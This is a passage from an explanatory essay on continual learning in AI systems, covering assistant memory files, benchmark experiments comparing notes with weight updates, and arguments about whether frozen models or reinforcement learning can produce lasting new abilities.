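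Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude reads the project's memory alongside the user's general memory, but not the memories of other projects. On paid plans, Claude can search old conversations when the user asks. By default it doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves government ID numbers, even on request.

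In both products it is the deployed system that learns, and only for one account, so another customer's Claude still counts refunds as sales.

These memories mostly hold information about the user, such as her role, colleagues, current projects and how she likes things written. A new employee needs to know this too, but Patel's editors also got better at editing, and he doubted that notes could capture much of that kind of learning.

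### Notes and skills in coding agents

Coding agents store more about the work itself. They use three main kinds of file:

| File | Who writes it | What it contains | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Mostly people | Commands, conventions and rules for the project | At the start of a session, with some parts only when relevant |
| The agent's own notes | The agent | Corrections, preferences, deadlines and decisions | An index at the start, details when it needs them |
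| Skills | Usually people | Steps for one kind of task, sometimes with programs to run | When the user asks for the skill or the task seems to match |

In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic advises users to add a line to the project instructions when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. The user notices the failure, works out the rule and writes it down, much as Patel did when he rewrote his prompts. Claude can do part of this itself by saving a correction in its own notes without being asked. These notes stay on one computer, so a colleague's Claude can't use the correction unless someone adds it to a file the team shares.

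Claude doesn't save anything it could work out again from the code, and Anthropic's examples of this include debugging fixes. This saves space, but an engineer who fixes a difficult bug also remembers the explanations that turned out to be wrong, and the repaired code doesn't contain those. Claude could save them as project notes if it judges them worth keeping.

Space is limited. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever is less. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. That is only about 5,000 words of English, though users can raise the limit. A separate file can hold the details, but they help only if the agent opens it when they are relevant.

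The agent may also read a rule and fail to follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context and may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Memories* says Codex can remember conventions and known pitfalls from earlier work, but tells teams to use their instruction files or documentation for any rule that must always apply.

A skill comes closest to storing an ability. OpenAI's *Customization* describes one as a folder with an instruction file and, optionally, programs, reference documents and templates. If the hard part of a task is a calculation, a saved program will do it the same way every time, whereas the model has to reinterpret written advice in each session. Teams can share skills, so the deployed system can improve for a whole company at once.

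### Being taught, and learning alone

Researchers can measure whether such notes make an agent better at its job. The most direct test is *Learning on the Job*, from July 2026. Its three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, but they have released their data and software.

The agent played a customer-service clerk at a bank. In each of 97 tasks it talked to a simulated customer, searched about 700 policy documents for the rules that applied, and changed the bank's records. A program then compared the records with the correct ones. The best published models solve about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt, and only about 40% even when the crucial documents are already in their context.

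The main model was Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers ran each task four times under each of three conditions:

- With no memory, the agent kept nothing from earlier attempts, though it could always search the policy documents.
- With experience, it found out after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and then wrote a rule for next time. After a success it recorded what had worked. After a failure it could record only what to avoid, because it didn't know the right answer.
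- With instruction, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. It then wrote a rule saying what to do for a customer in that situation, and software refused to save the rule if it omitted an important detail.

The agent attempted every task once before it attempted any of them again. The published results for each task give these totals:

| Tasks solved, out of 97 | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
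|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Experience | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Instruction | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

Over all four attempts, the success rate was 0.064 with no memory. Experience raised it by 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.072), and instruction raised it by 0.106 (0.057 to 0.157). These averages understate the agent's final performance because they include the first attempt, when it had no relevant lessons yet.

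Without memory, the agent never solved 84 of the tasks. With experience it solved 5 of those at least once, and with instruction it solved 22. A verdict of "wrong" doesn't show which of the agent's many choices was the mistake, so the agent that learned alone had to happen on a solution before it could save one, while the instructed agent could save the solution to a task it had never solved.

After solving a task, the agent solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time (23 of 26) when it learned from experience and 65% of the time (28 of 43) when it learned from instruction. This is weak evidence that lessons last longer when the learner works them out, because the samples are small and the instructed agent was trying to repeat harder tasks. Ten of its 15 failures to repeat a solution were on tasks that the agent without memory never solved.

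Even the agent without memory repeated its successes 61% of the time, because most of them were on the same few easy tasks. Suppose an agent always solves one task and solves each of ten others a tenth of the time. Its average success rate is 2/11, or 18%, but the chance that it repeats a success is

(1 + 10 × 0.1²) / (1 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.55.

The instructed agent's 65% is therefore little evidence of retention. Claude Sonnet 5 did better on the same test. With instruction, it retained 83% of its successes, compared with 70% without memory, and its overall success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

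The researchers left Sonnet out of the experience condition because of the cost, so the comparison between learning alone and being taught comes only from the weaker model. They expect a stronger model to learn more by itself, since it would have more successes to record.

The researchers argue that the agent did more than look up saved answers for these 97 banking customers. The simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. The rules also helped a different model. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 0.289 with the rules that Sonnet had collected, compared with 0.170 with its own. Sonnet improved to 0.314 with Mistral's rules. A company could therefore replace its model and keep the lessons, which it can't do when the lessons are in the weights.

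But the first attempts suggest that the rules were narrow. By the end of the first round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agent did about as well on first attempts as it did with no memory. A lesson about one customer didn't noticeably help with another. The researchers suspect that this is because each task depends on its own rule, and they may well be right. Still, Patel's editors improved on episodes they had never edited before, and this experiment doesn't show that kind of improvement.

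Like FunSearch's database, this result suggests that a system can accumulate knowledge while its weights stay fixed. For originality, though, the experience condition matters more than instruction, because nobody gives a scientist the right answer after a failed attempt at an open problem. The gain in that condition was real but small. The feedback was also always correct, whereas a real customer's complaint can be late or mistaken, or never come.

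### Improvement over weeks

Four attempts at a task give a system little experience. There seems to be no 2026 study that follows an assistant in ordinary use for weeks and measures whether its work improves.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for its new memory system. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These scores compare last year's software with this year's, so the improvement came from OpenAI's engineers and not from anything ChatGPT experienced. They also measure only whether a reply makes proper use of what the user has said, so an assistant could score 100% without getting any better at a task like editing transcripts over months of use.

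Some researchers have measured decline instead. *Learning on the Job* cites 2026 work by Zahn and Chana, who found that compaction lost 60% of the facts in an agent's context and silently dropped rules about how it should behave. It also cites AgingBench, a test of how deployed agents get worse over time. The causes it examines include interference between similar notes and failure to update everything that depends on a corrected fact. More notes can therefore make an agent worse even though its weights haven't changed.

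### Slower routes into the weights

Notes help whoever has access to them, but a lesson can reach every user only if it gets into the weights of a later model. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user's settings allow it, but by default it doesn't train on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. That protects confidential material, but it also means the next model doesn't learn from many of the places where an assistant could learn the details of a job.

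When a developer trains new models on users' data, learning occurs across successive models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a new model's improvement comes from that data and how much from the developer's other changes.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a more ambitious arrangement, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Many copies of a model would do different jobs, and a central model would regularly absorb what they had learned. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but he doubts that the millionth would learn much that the others hadn't.

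Some companies already update weights far more often. Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company said it trained Tab by reinforcement learning on whether people accepted the suggestions. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours.

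Cursor gave an example of how the scoring could work. Suppose the company wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

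which is above zero only when p is more than 25%. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Each version of Tab is frozen until the next one replaces it hours later, so the learning still happens across successive models. This works because programmers accept or reject an enormous number of Tab's suggestions within seconds of seeing them, and each suggestion is a very small piece of work. Training also averages their preferences. If one programmer likes long suggestions and most others reject them, training will tend to make long suggestions rarer for everybody.

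Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells a version of this to other companies. According to Inc. Russia, a client takes an open model, connects Trajectory's platform to its own applications and collects data on how well the model does. The platform then retrains the model automatically. Harvey uses the platform for contract analysis, and Rogo uses it for valuing companies. The founders compare today's models to brilliant graduate students in their first job, and say the economy prefers people with thirty years' experience. Because each client can train its own version, a correction that suits one law firm doesn't have to change another firm's model. However, this description comes from the company, and Inc. Russia gives no measurements of how much any client's model has improved.

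Patel's essay illustrates his complaint that every small part of a job would need its own training. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this, since classifying images is a textbook problem. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares its slides differently. Automatic retraining would make each round of training cheaper. But one laboratory's judgements about its slides provide far less feedback than Cursor gets in a minute, so the model would need to learn much more from each example.

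### Two forecasts about continual learning

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

With only weeks of the year left, that looks wrong, at least for products that people can use. According to Anthropic's documentation in late November 2026, each Claude Code session still began with a fresh context, and files carried knowledge from one session to the next. A company could have something better that it hasn't released.

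Douglas's defenders can point out that "satisfying" is vague. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks simply scaling up current systems will produce something "indistinguishable" from the way people learn. If only behaviour counts, a good memory might be enough, and the 2026 products have made some progress towards that. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, wants a system that gathers its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, figures out which problem it is trying to solve, and absorbs what it learns without overwriting what it knew. Notes easily meet the last requirement because they don't change the model's weights. None of the products above meets all three, and even by Lambert's more lenient test, no one has yet shown a deployed assistant improving at a whole job as an employee does.

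Patel's December 2025 forecast has held up better. He wrote that in 2026 the labs would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He was right about the partial progress, since ChatGPT and Claude now retain more from ordinary use than they did a year earlier. But OpenAI and Anthropic call these features memory, while smaller firms such as Trajectory and The Memory Company talk about continual learning.

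One of Patel's reasons for expecting slow progress is weaker than the forecast itself. AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser, and he argues that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. But it may be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately, and people also go to school before they start work. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but replies that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company, which no general course can cover.

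The 5-to-10-year estimate can't be confirmed before the end of 2030, but it would be refuted if a system in 2028 could learn a job the way a person does. No such system is on sale in late 2026. This is only slight evidence for Patel's forecast, because it is also consistent with a much more optimistic one.

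## Whether lasting learning requires changing the weights

Cursor retrains its Tab model every few hours, but most assistants keep the same weights and store what they learn as notes. Frozen weights need not limit what a system can learn if notes and a long context can eventually do everything that changed weights would do. Otherwise, a model that spends a year on one problem will reach a limit, however carefully it keeps its notes.

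A model might not need to change its weights to learn, because it can keep notes. Anything a person can put into words can go into a file, a context window can hold several novels, and models keep getting better at using what is in it. Physicists don't memorise every paper either. But by the time a physicist reads a new paper, years of study have changed her brain, whereas a model with frozen weights reads its thousandth note with the same weights as its first.

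### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks discussions of continual learning should focus on how models gain knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about a subject. He thinks most focus instead on keeping a model from losing track of information, and so propose longer contexts and better notes. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years in between, and that no text, however long, would make GPT-2 (a 2019 model) perform like GPT-5.

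Byrnes's main argument is about imitation. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and since people learn, we might hope that a good enough imitator would imitate their learning too. Byrnes tests this idea on a simpler learner, a 2013 program that taught itself to play Atari games. It began with random moves and adjusted its weights as it played. Suppose we train a network of the kind used in language models to predict this program's moves over a million rounds of practice, then freeze the network.

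1. The frozen network can copy the player at any one level of skill, because a player at that level always responds to the screen in the same way.
2. To copy the player's improvement, it would have to work out how each round of practice changes the player's weights, and how those changes affect the next move.
3. It would have to do this entirely in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context. Byrnes doesn't believe that millions of updates to another large network can fit there.
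4. So the only practical way to find out what the player would know after a million rounds is to run the million rounds and change real weights. The learning then comes from that procedure, and imitation has nothing to do with it.

Byrnes thinks the same is true of imitating people. A model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics. He doubts that it can reproduce the learning that happens in between, at least in a way that would extend to years of work on a field nobody has written about yet. He suggests putting a textbook on an unfamiliar science into a frozen model's context and asking the model to criticise the field and build on it. He expects the model to fail.

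Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and his argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps training its weights. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

### Can a frozen model learn from a textbook?

Some researchers conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, and one reader asked Byrnes why that wouldn't be enough. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis h and revises it as data arrives:

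P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data).

This method can learn anything, provided the right hypothesis starts with a nonzero probability. If P(h) starts at zero, no data can raise it. Byrnes replied that a whole learning algorithm, running for millions of steps, lies far outside the hypotheses a frozen model can represent. The reader had also suggested getting around this limit by learning as much as possible in the context, turning it into training data, retraining the model and repeating. That might work, but it requires changing the weights.

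Another reader described an agent with a frozen model and a database, which the agent might fill over time with the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. The reader couldn't see why this shouldn't count as learning. Byrnes said it wasn't what he meant by "real" continual learning, and that others could call it what they liked.

The disagreement is partly about a word, but it is also about whether a frozen model can understand an unfamiliar textbook from its context. If it can, it may be able to write the next chapter, save it, and start from there in the next session. Otherwise, a bigger database won't help. The Atari example doesn't answer this question, because reading a textbook is much easier than reliving the work that led to it. Students learn calculus in a year without repeating the two centuries that mathematicians spent putting it on a firm footing. Similarly,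 a frozen model doesn't have to simulate a scientist's whole career if the results fit in a book it can understand.

The strongest reply to the original objection came from a reader who asked what happens when we freeze a system that learns continually. At that moment it still has all the understanding it has gained. So if today's frozen models lack real understanding, the cause must be how they learned, and more learning of the same kind wouldn't fix it. If they do have real understanding, continual learning only has to add to it without damaging it. Fixed weights would then matter only for ideas that take more learning than one session and its notes can hold.

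A frozen model that can use a computer can also write and run a program that trains a different network, which Byrnes's argument allows. The language model's own weights stay fixed, but the deployed system then contains a network that has learned through weight changes, as Byrnes has in mind.

### Would constant retraining be enough?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI alignment, was more pessimistic in an online debate about how soon AI might match human abilities. He thinks that continually training a language model, with methods and designs like today's, wouldn't enable it to quickly pick up an analogy, form a new concept or rework an old one as people do. In his view, more training gives a model more "partial concepts", but it needs a great many examples for each and mostly gains what is already in the data. For instance, a model with a partial concept of a refund might handle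 every ordinary refund but make a mistake when a customer returns half of a gift that someone else bought.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks people are wrong to assume that a language model would gain as much as a person from a missing ability, such as getting feedback from experiments, because the model may lack the mental machinery a person already has for using it. People make this assumption after imagining themselves without the ability and noticing how much better they would think if they got it back.

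Benson-Tilsen's opponent in the debate argued that the lack of long-term memory and weight updates explains most of what models get wrong. A person who fails at a hard task for four hours may still solve it in forty, because small successes accumulate, while models tend to get stuck in loops. Another reply was that models need to get better at learning from few examples, which continual learning wouldn't achieve. The opponent also mentioned BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Some entries reached about the level of GPT-2, which suggests that models need so much text partly because developers have had little reason to use less. Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, and said he would take more notice if a model created interesting new concepts.

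His claim resembles Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people. But his claim is a prediction about what training can't do, and nobody in the debate offered an experiment that tests it directly.

### Notes and weights on the same puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares saved notes with weight changes on the same series of puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and the solver has to infer the rule from examples. In the main series, 25 rules each came up eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid every time, so the solver could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

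Each wrong answer cost one point and so did each example the solver asked for. Failing a puzzle cost the full 16 points. After 200 puzzles, the researchers froze the system and gave it two tests, one with fresh grids for the 25 old rules and one with 100 rules it had never met. They compared its spending U with the spending U₀ of the same system when they wiped its memory before every puzzle:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

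If the wiped system uses 80% of its points and the learner uses 60%, the learner saves (80 − 60)/80, or 0.25. The main student was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights. Its teacher was the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. "Guidance" in the table means instructions to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it.

| What the system kept | Saved on old rules | Saved on unseen rules |
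|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Notes that GLM wrote for Qwen, with guidance for both | 0.34 | Nothing measurable |
| GLM's own notes, with guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| Changes to Qwen's weights, with GLM as teacher | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Good notes worked well for rules that came back. On new rules, the trained model improved measurably, but none of the systems that relied on notes did. Notes could in principle have helped there too, because the new rules combine operations from the same library of 160 as the earlier ones. A solver that noticed and recorded the common operations could have reused them.

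To change the weights, the researchers let Qwen play and recorded the situations it got into. GLM, using guidance that Qwen wasn't given, produced its own reply in each situation, and training adjusted a small set of added weights to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles with the agent software before training, and between 47 and 52 after it. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the software, since the untrained model solved 31 in a simpler set-up without tools, but the trained scores were well above 31 too. Giving the untrained model the guidance raised its score to only 22 to 33.

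This is the best evidence so far that changing the weights can build a general skill where notes fail. But Qwen learned by copying a better player, so the result doesn't show that a model can build that skill from its own experience. Lenton and colleagues also tried training without a teacher, using reinforcement learning and a method in which the model learns from its own answers, but those attempts failed. The models were small, and the puzzles came from the easiest of the three ARC collections.

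Some of the notes failed because GLM often didn't see them when it needed them. Without guidance, GLM saved a rule in words for every type of puzzle, but the software showed it only six notes at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle was next. When a puzzle type returned, GLM received the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. Better retrieval would fix that, but it wouldn't obviously help with rules that were never written down.

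### When the context was enough

Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, another small model. Two rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. Four trained all the weights, on correct answers or by reinforcement learning and related methods. Of the remaining two, one compressed new material into a small added component, and the other made temporary changes while the model read.

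In one experiment, a model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises the prompt and keeps the best version, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. SDFT instead trained the weights on new material while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above where they had started.

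So a system can lose knowledge stored in instructions as well as knowledge stored in weights. But the forgetting here is partly due to the experiment's rules, which made GEPA carry a single prompt from one subject to the next. Repeatedly rewriting one document risks losing what it held. An ordinary coding agent could avoid much of that loss because it would keep separate files for finance and biology and open whichever it needed.

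Another experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA again learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 by the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers call this failure "catastrophic memorizing", meaning that the model can't revise one belief without affecting others.

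GEPA's revisions were guided by scores on the validation facts, so some of its lead may come from being tuned on the facts used to test it. The largest gain from any weight-training method was 6.2 points, or about three questions out of 50. When Harrington and colleagues excluded formatting-only edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared, but most methods learned almost nothing. Two methods that train on the model's own attempts still improved slightly, to about 0.22; one of them had scored 0.17 before any training.

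Storing lessons in the context worked worst where the evidence was weak and scattered. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GEPA filled the prompt with generic advice about financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. SDFT was right about 62% of the time on later years, compared with 50% for guessing. A faint pattern across thousands of pages is plausibly easier to absorb into weights than to put into a sentence, which is close to what Patel says about his editors' taste. But each year had only 50 test reports, and guessing would get 31 or more of them (62%) right about 6% of the time.

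A written playbook of advice from earlier attempts helped a 32-billion-weight model do multi-step jobs in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. Its success rate on three-step jobs rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training a smaller model's weights on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate on three-step jobs from zero to 40.0%. Because the two methods used different models, we can't tell which is better. Both models were much less reliable on longer jobs, and the trained one completed only 6.7% of those with ten steps.

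### Following a method and finding one

These differences suggest that what the context contains matters as much as how long it is. In *AhaBench*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave frozen models a worked example of a mathematical computation and then asked them to do a similar one. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when it was given the answer, an explanation and code from the first problem, but only 6% when it was given just the answer. All seven models tested this way scored higher with all three than with the answer alone, by 32 to 90 percentage points.

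A frozen model can therefore learn a method very well from its context when someone has written the method out. Reconstructing the method from a result is much harder, and closer to research. The banking agent likewise learned far more from instruction than from its own attempts.

A second test in *AhaBench* has no teacher. The model reads a strange, incomplete story and asks up to 20 short questions to work out what really happened. Each story has a different solution, so the model can benefit from earlier ones only by asking better questions. For example, after a story in which someone mistakes one object for another, the model might learn to check early whether an object is what it seems.

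After seeing six solved stories, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37.06 out of 100, compared with 24.49 without them. It was the only one of the five models tested whose gain was clearly larger than chance. Its score was still far below the 86 or more it reached on stories that came with many of the right questions already asked. In-context learning can therefore improve a general strategy and not only recall, but the evidence comes from one model on seven stories, with a very short history. Cheng and colleagues designed the test to accept systems that update their weights, but they report results only for models with frozen weights.

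### Knowing a fact and using it

Training a fact into the weights doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that has memorised that H&M left Russia but still recommends shopping at H&M in Moscow. Simply asking the model whether H&M left Russia would not reveal this problem.

ImprintBench, which *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces, tests for this sort of failure. Its questions come from recent news, changes to open-source software and the changing preferences of individual users. Besides plain recall, they cover five abilities, which we can illustrate with the H&M case:

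- Updating an old belief, so that the model no longer counts Russia among the countries where the chain has shops.
- Recognising an indirect reference, such as "the Swedish chain that closed its Moscow shops".
- Combining a new fact with older knowledge, for example to work out which rival might take over its customers.
- Noticing that a fact matters when nobody mentions it, as when a tourist asks where to buy a cheap coat in Moscow.
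- Recognising what it doesn't know, such as the date of a reopening that nobody has announced.

Methods that look up stored text and methods that train the weights both failed systematically, which suggests that moving knowledge into the weights isn't enough by itself. The two kinds of method can fail for different reasons. The software may never retrieve the note about H&M, because the tourist's question doesn't mention the company. A trained model always has the fact available, but may connect it only to questions that resemble those in its training.

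Experience in the context also doesn't reliably change a model's habits. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested whether models change their behaviour after such experience without being asked to remember anything. None of the 17 models scored above 66%. They were much better at acquiring a preference (75.0%) than at learning to hold back from something (17.6%). Researchers can also waste time by returning to an approach that has already failed, but people usually stop after a while without a reminder.

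### Ways of writing experience into the weights

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that today's systems have excellent memory in their weights and in their contexts, but no way to move information between the two. Several research groups are trying to develop one. Simply training on new text works poorly because each statement appears in only one form, and the model may learn little more than the wording.

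SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model write its own training data. Given a new passage, the model writes notes that restate it and draw out its implications, and a small weight update trains the model on them. If the notes contain mistakes, the model can be trained on those too. The researchers then ask questions about the passage without showing it. They reinforce the kinds of notes that led to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones. Its accuracy was 32.7% before training on the passage, 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL. But its accuracy on earlier passages declined as it was trained on new ones.

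Sparse memory finetuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to reduce forgetting by changing only a few weights. Their model contains a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. When the model is trained on a new fact, training changes only the slots that it uses heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. The researchers taught the model new facts and then tested it on older general knowledge. For the same amount of new learning, its score on the older knowledge fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA (a common method that trains a small set of added weights), and by 11% with the sparse method. However, the facts were short and independent of each other, and a new theory might need changes to slots that the model uses all the time for ordinary text.

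**Parts that change at different speeds.** Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Google researchers, describes a model whose parts update at different rates, rather than one divided neatly into frozen weights and a temporary context. One part might change every hundred tokens, another every hundred thousand, and the slowest hardly at all. A passing detail would affect only the fast part, while a pattern that keeps returning would eventually change the slow ones. The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle, and it predicted text better than standard models of similar size. But Hope was small by commercial standards, and predicting text well doesn't show that a model can get better at a job.

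*Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026) adds a separate offline phase in which training transfers what the model's short-term parts have picked up into longer-lasting weights. The model then "dreams", meaning it generates practice material and trains on it. OpenAI uses the same word for a process that rewrites notes rather than weights. A scheduled phase would also give a developer a chance to test the new version before anyone uses it, a step that the analyst's nightly retraining scheme lacked.

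**Lessons from use.** Online Experiential Learning (March 2026) starts from records of the model at work. A model first extracts general lessons from them, such as "check whether refunds are in the total". Training then adjusts the weights so that the model responds without the lessons as it did when they were in its context. If q is a question and L the lessons, the aim is to bring

P(answer | q) close to P(answer | L, q).

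The updated model then produces new records, and the cycle repeats. In tests on text-based games, the model improved over successive rounds and kept its performance on unrelated tasks. Extracted lessons also worked better than the raw records.

This last method depends heavily on in-context learning, because one round can train into the weights only what the model could already do with the lessons in its context. The method would fail on Byrnes's unfamiliar textbook if the model couldn't understand the book by reading it. But repeated rounds might go further. Once the first chapter is in the weights, the whole context is free for the second, which the model may then understand better. Whether understanding builds up this way over many rounds is the most important unanswered question about consolidation.

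None of these methods has removed the trade-off between learning new facts and losing old ones. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compared facts gained with facts lost in many trained versions of several models, varying the training speed and how much of the model could change. Gains and losses rose together in all the models, though some versions gained more facts than they lost. Notes have a similar problem. Lenton and colleagues cite 2026 work in which agents that revised their own instructions and tools also forgot severely as their tasks changed.

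### What a test of originality would need

Nearly all these experiments are short. SEAL learned separate passages, the Wikipedia experiment covered three monthly changes, and the ARC series had 200 puzzles. *AhaBench* also has models run a vending business for a simulated year, but they make each decision from the current state of the business and at most eight short summaries of recent events. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to real jobs. More than 50 experts helped create its 120 professional tasks, which have five levels each, though that is still far less than months of work. Feedback and revision raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. The best system finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

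The experiments also use problems whose answers someone already knew. An unseen ARC rule is new to the system, but a person wrote it by combining familiar operations, so solving it is exploration in Boden's sense. None of these studies tested whether changing the weights makes a system more likely to form a concept that its field lacks.

Researchers could test this with a textbook like Byrnes's. They could write one on an invented branch of mathematics, give it to one copy of a model as text, and train it into the weights of another. Both copies would then work on open questions in that branch for several weeks with the same computing budget. A proof checker could confirm the results, and mathematicians could judge whether either copy had introduced a useful definition that wasn't in the book. A third copy should have both the text and the training, because changing the weights may matter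 mainly by helping the model understand what it reads.

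## Whether training on its own attempts widens what a model can do

In the puzzle experiment where changing the weights helped most, a small model learned by copying a stronger one. For a problem nobody has solved, there is no solver to copy. A system working on such a problem has only its own attempts and a verifier's assessment of each, which reinforcement learning can use to train it. Silver and Sutton expect such experience to take a system beyond what people know. But reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model has already produced. It might make answers the model could already find more likely without enabling it to find any others. In that case, a system could train for years without becoming more original.

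### Measuring reach

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Averaged over a test, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k is a rough measure of how many problems the model can solve at all. Training can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the chance of solving each in one attempt as follows:

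| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 3% | 11.5% | 97.6% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | about 40% | 54.8% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but the earlier model is better for someone who can check a hundred answers. In a hundred attempts, the earlier model has a 95% chance of solving problem B at least once, compared with less than 10% for the trained model.

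In practice p is unknown, so researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 200, the estimated pass@100 is about 75%.

Pass@k suits the question of originality better than accuracy does, because a discovery has to happen only once.

### Better accuracy, narrower reach

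Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

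They also followed a 7-billion-weight model through its training and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in the range of problems the model could solve came later. Three of the five other training algorithms they tried did not lower pass@256, so some of the narrowing may come from training too long with a particular method.

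The trained models solved few problems that the starting models had not. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

The training method accounts for much of this. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training gives it eight attempts. More than 99% of the time, all eight fail and there is nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates for other problems change the same weights and can make success on this one even rarer. Yue and colleagues also note that a language model has vastly more possible moves than a Go program. It therefore relies on pretraining to produce attempts plausible enough to earn any reward at all, but pretraining also keeps those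 attempts close to what it already does.

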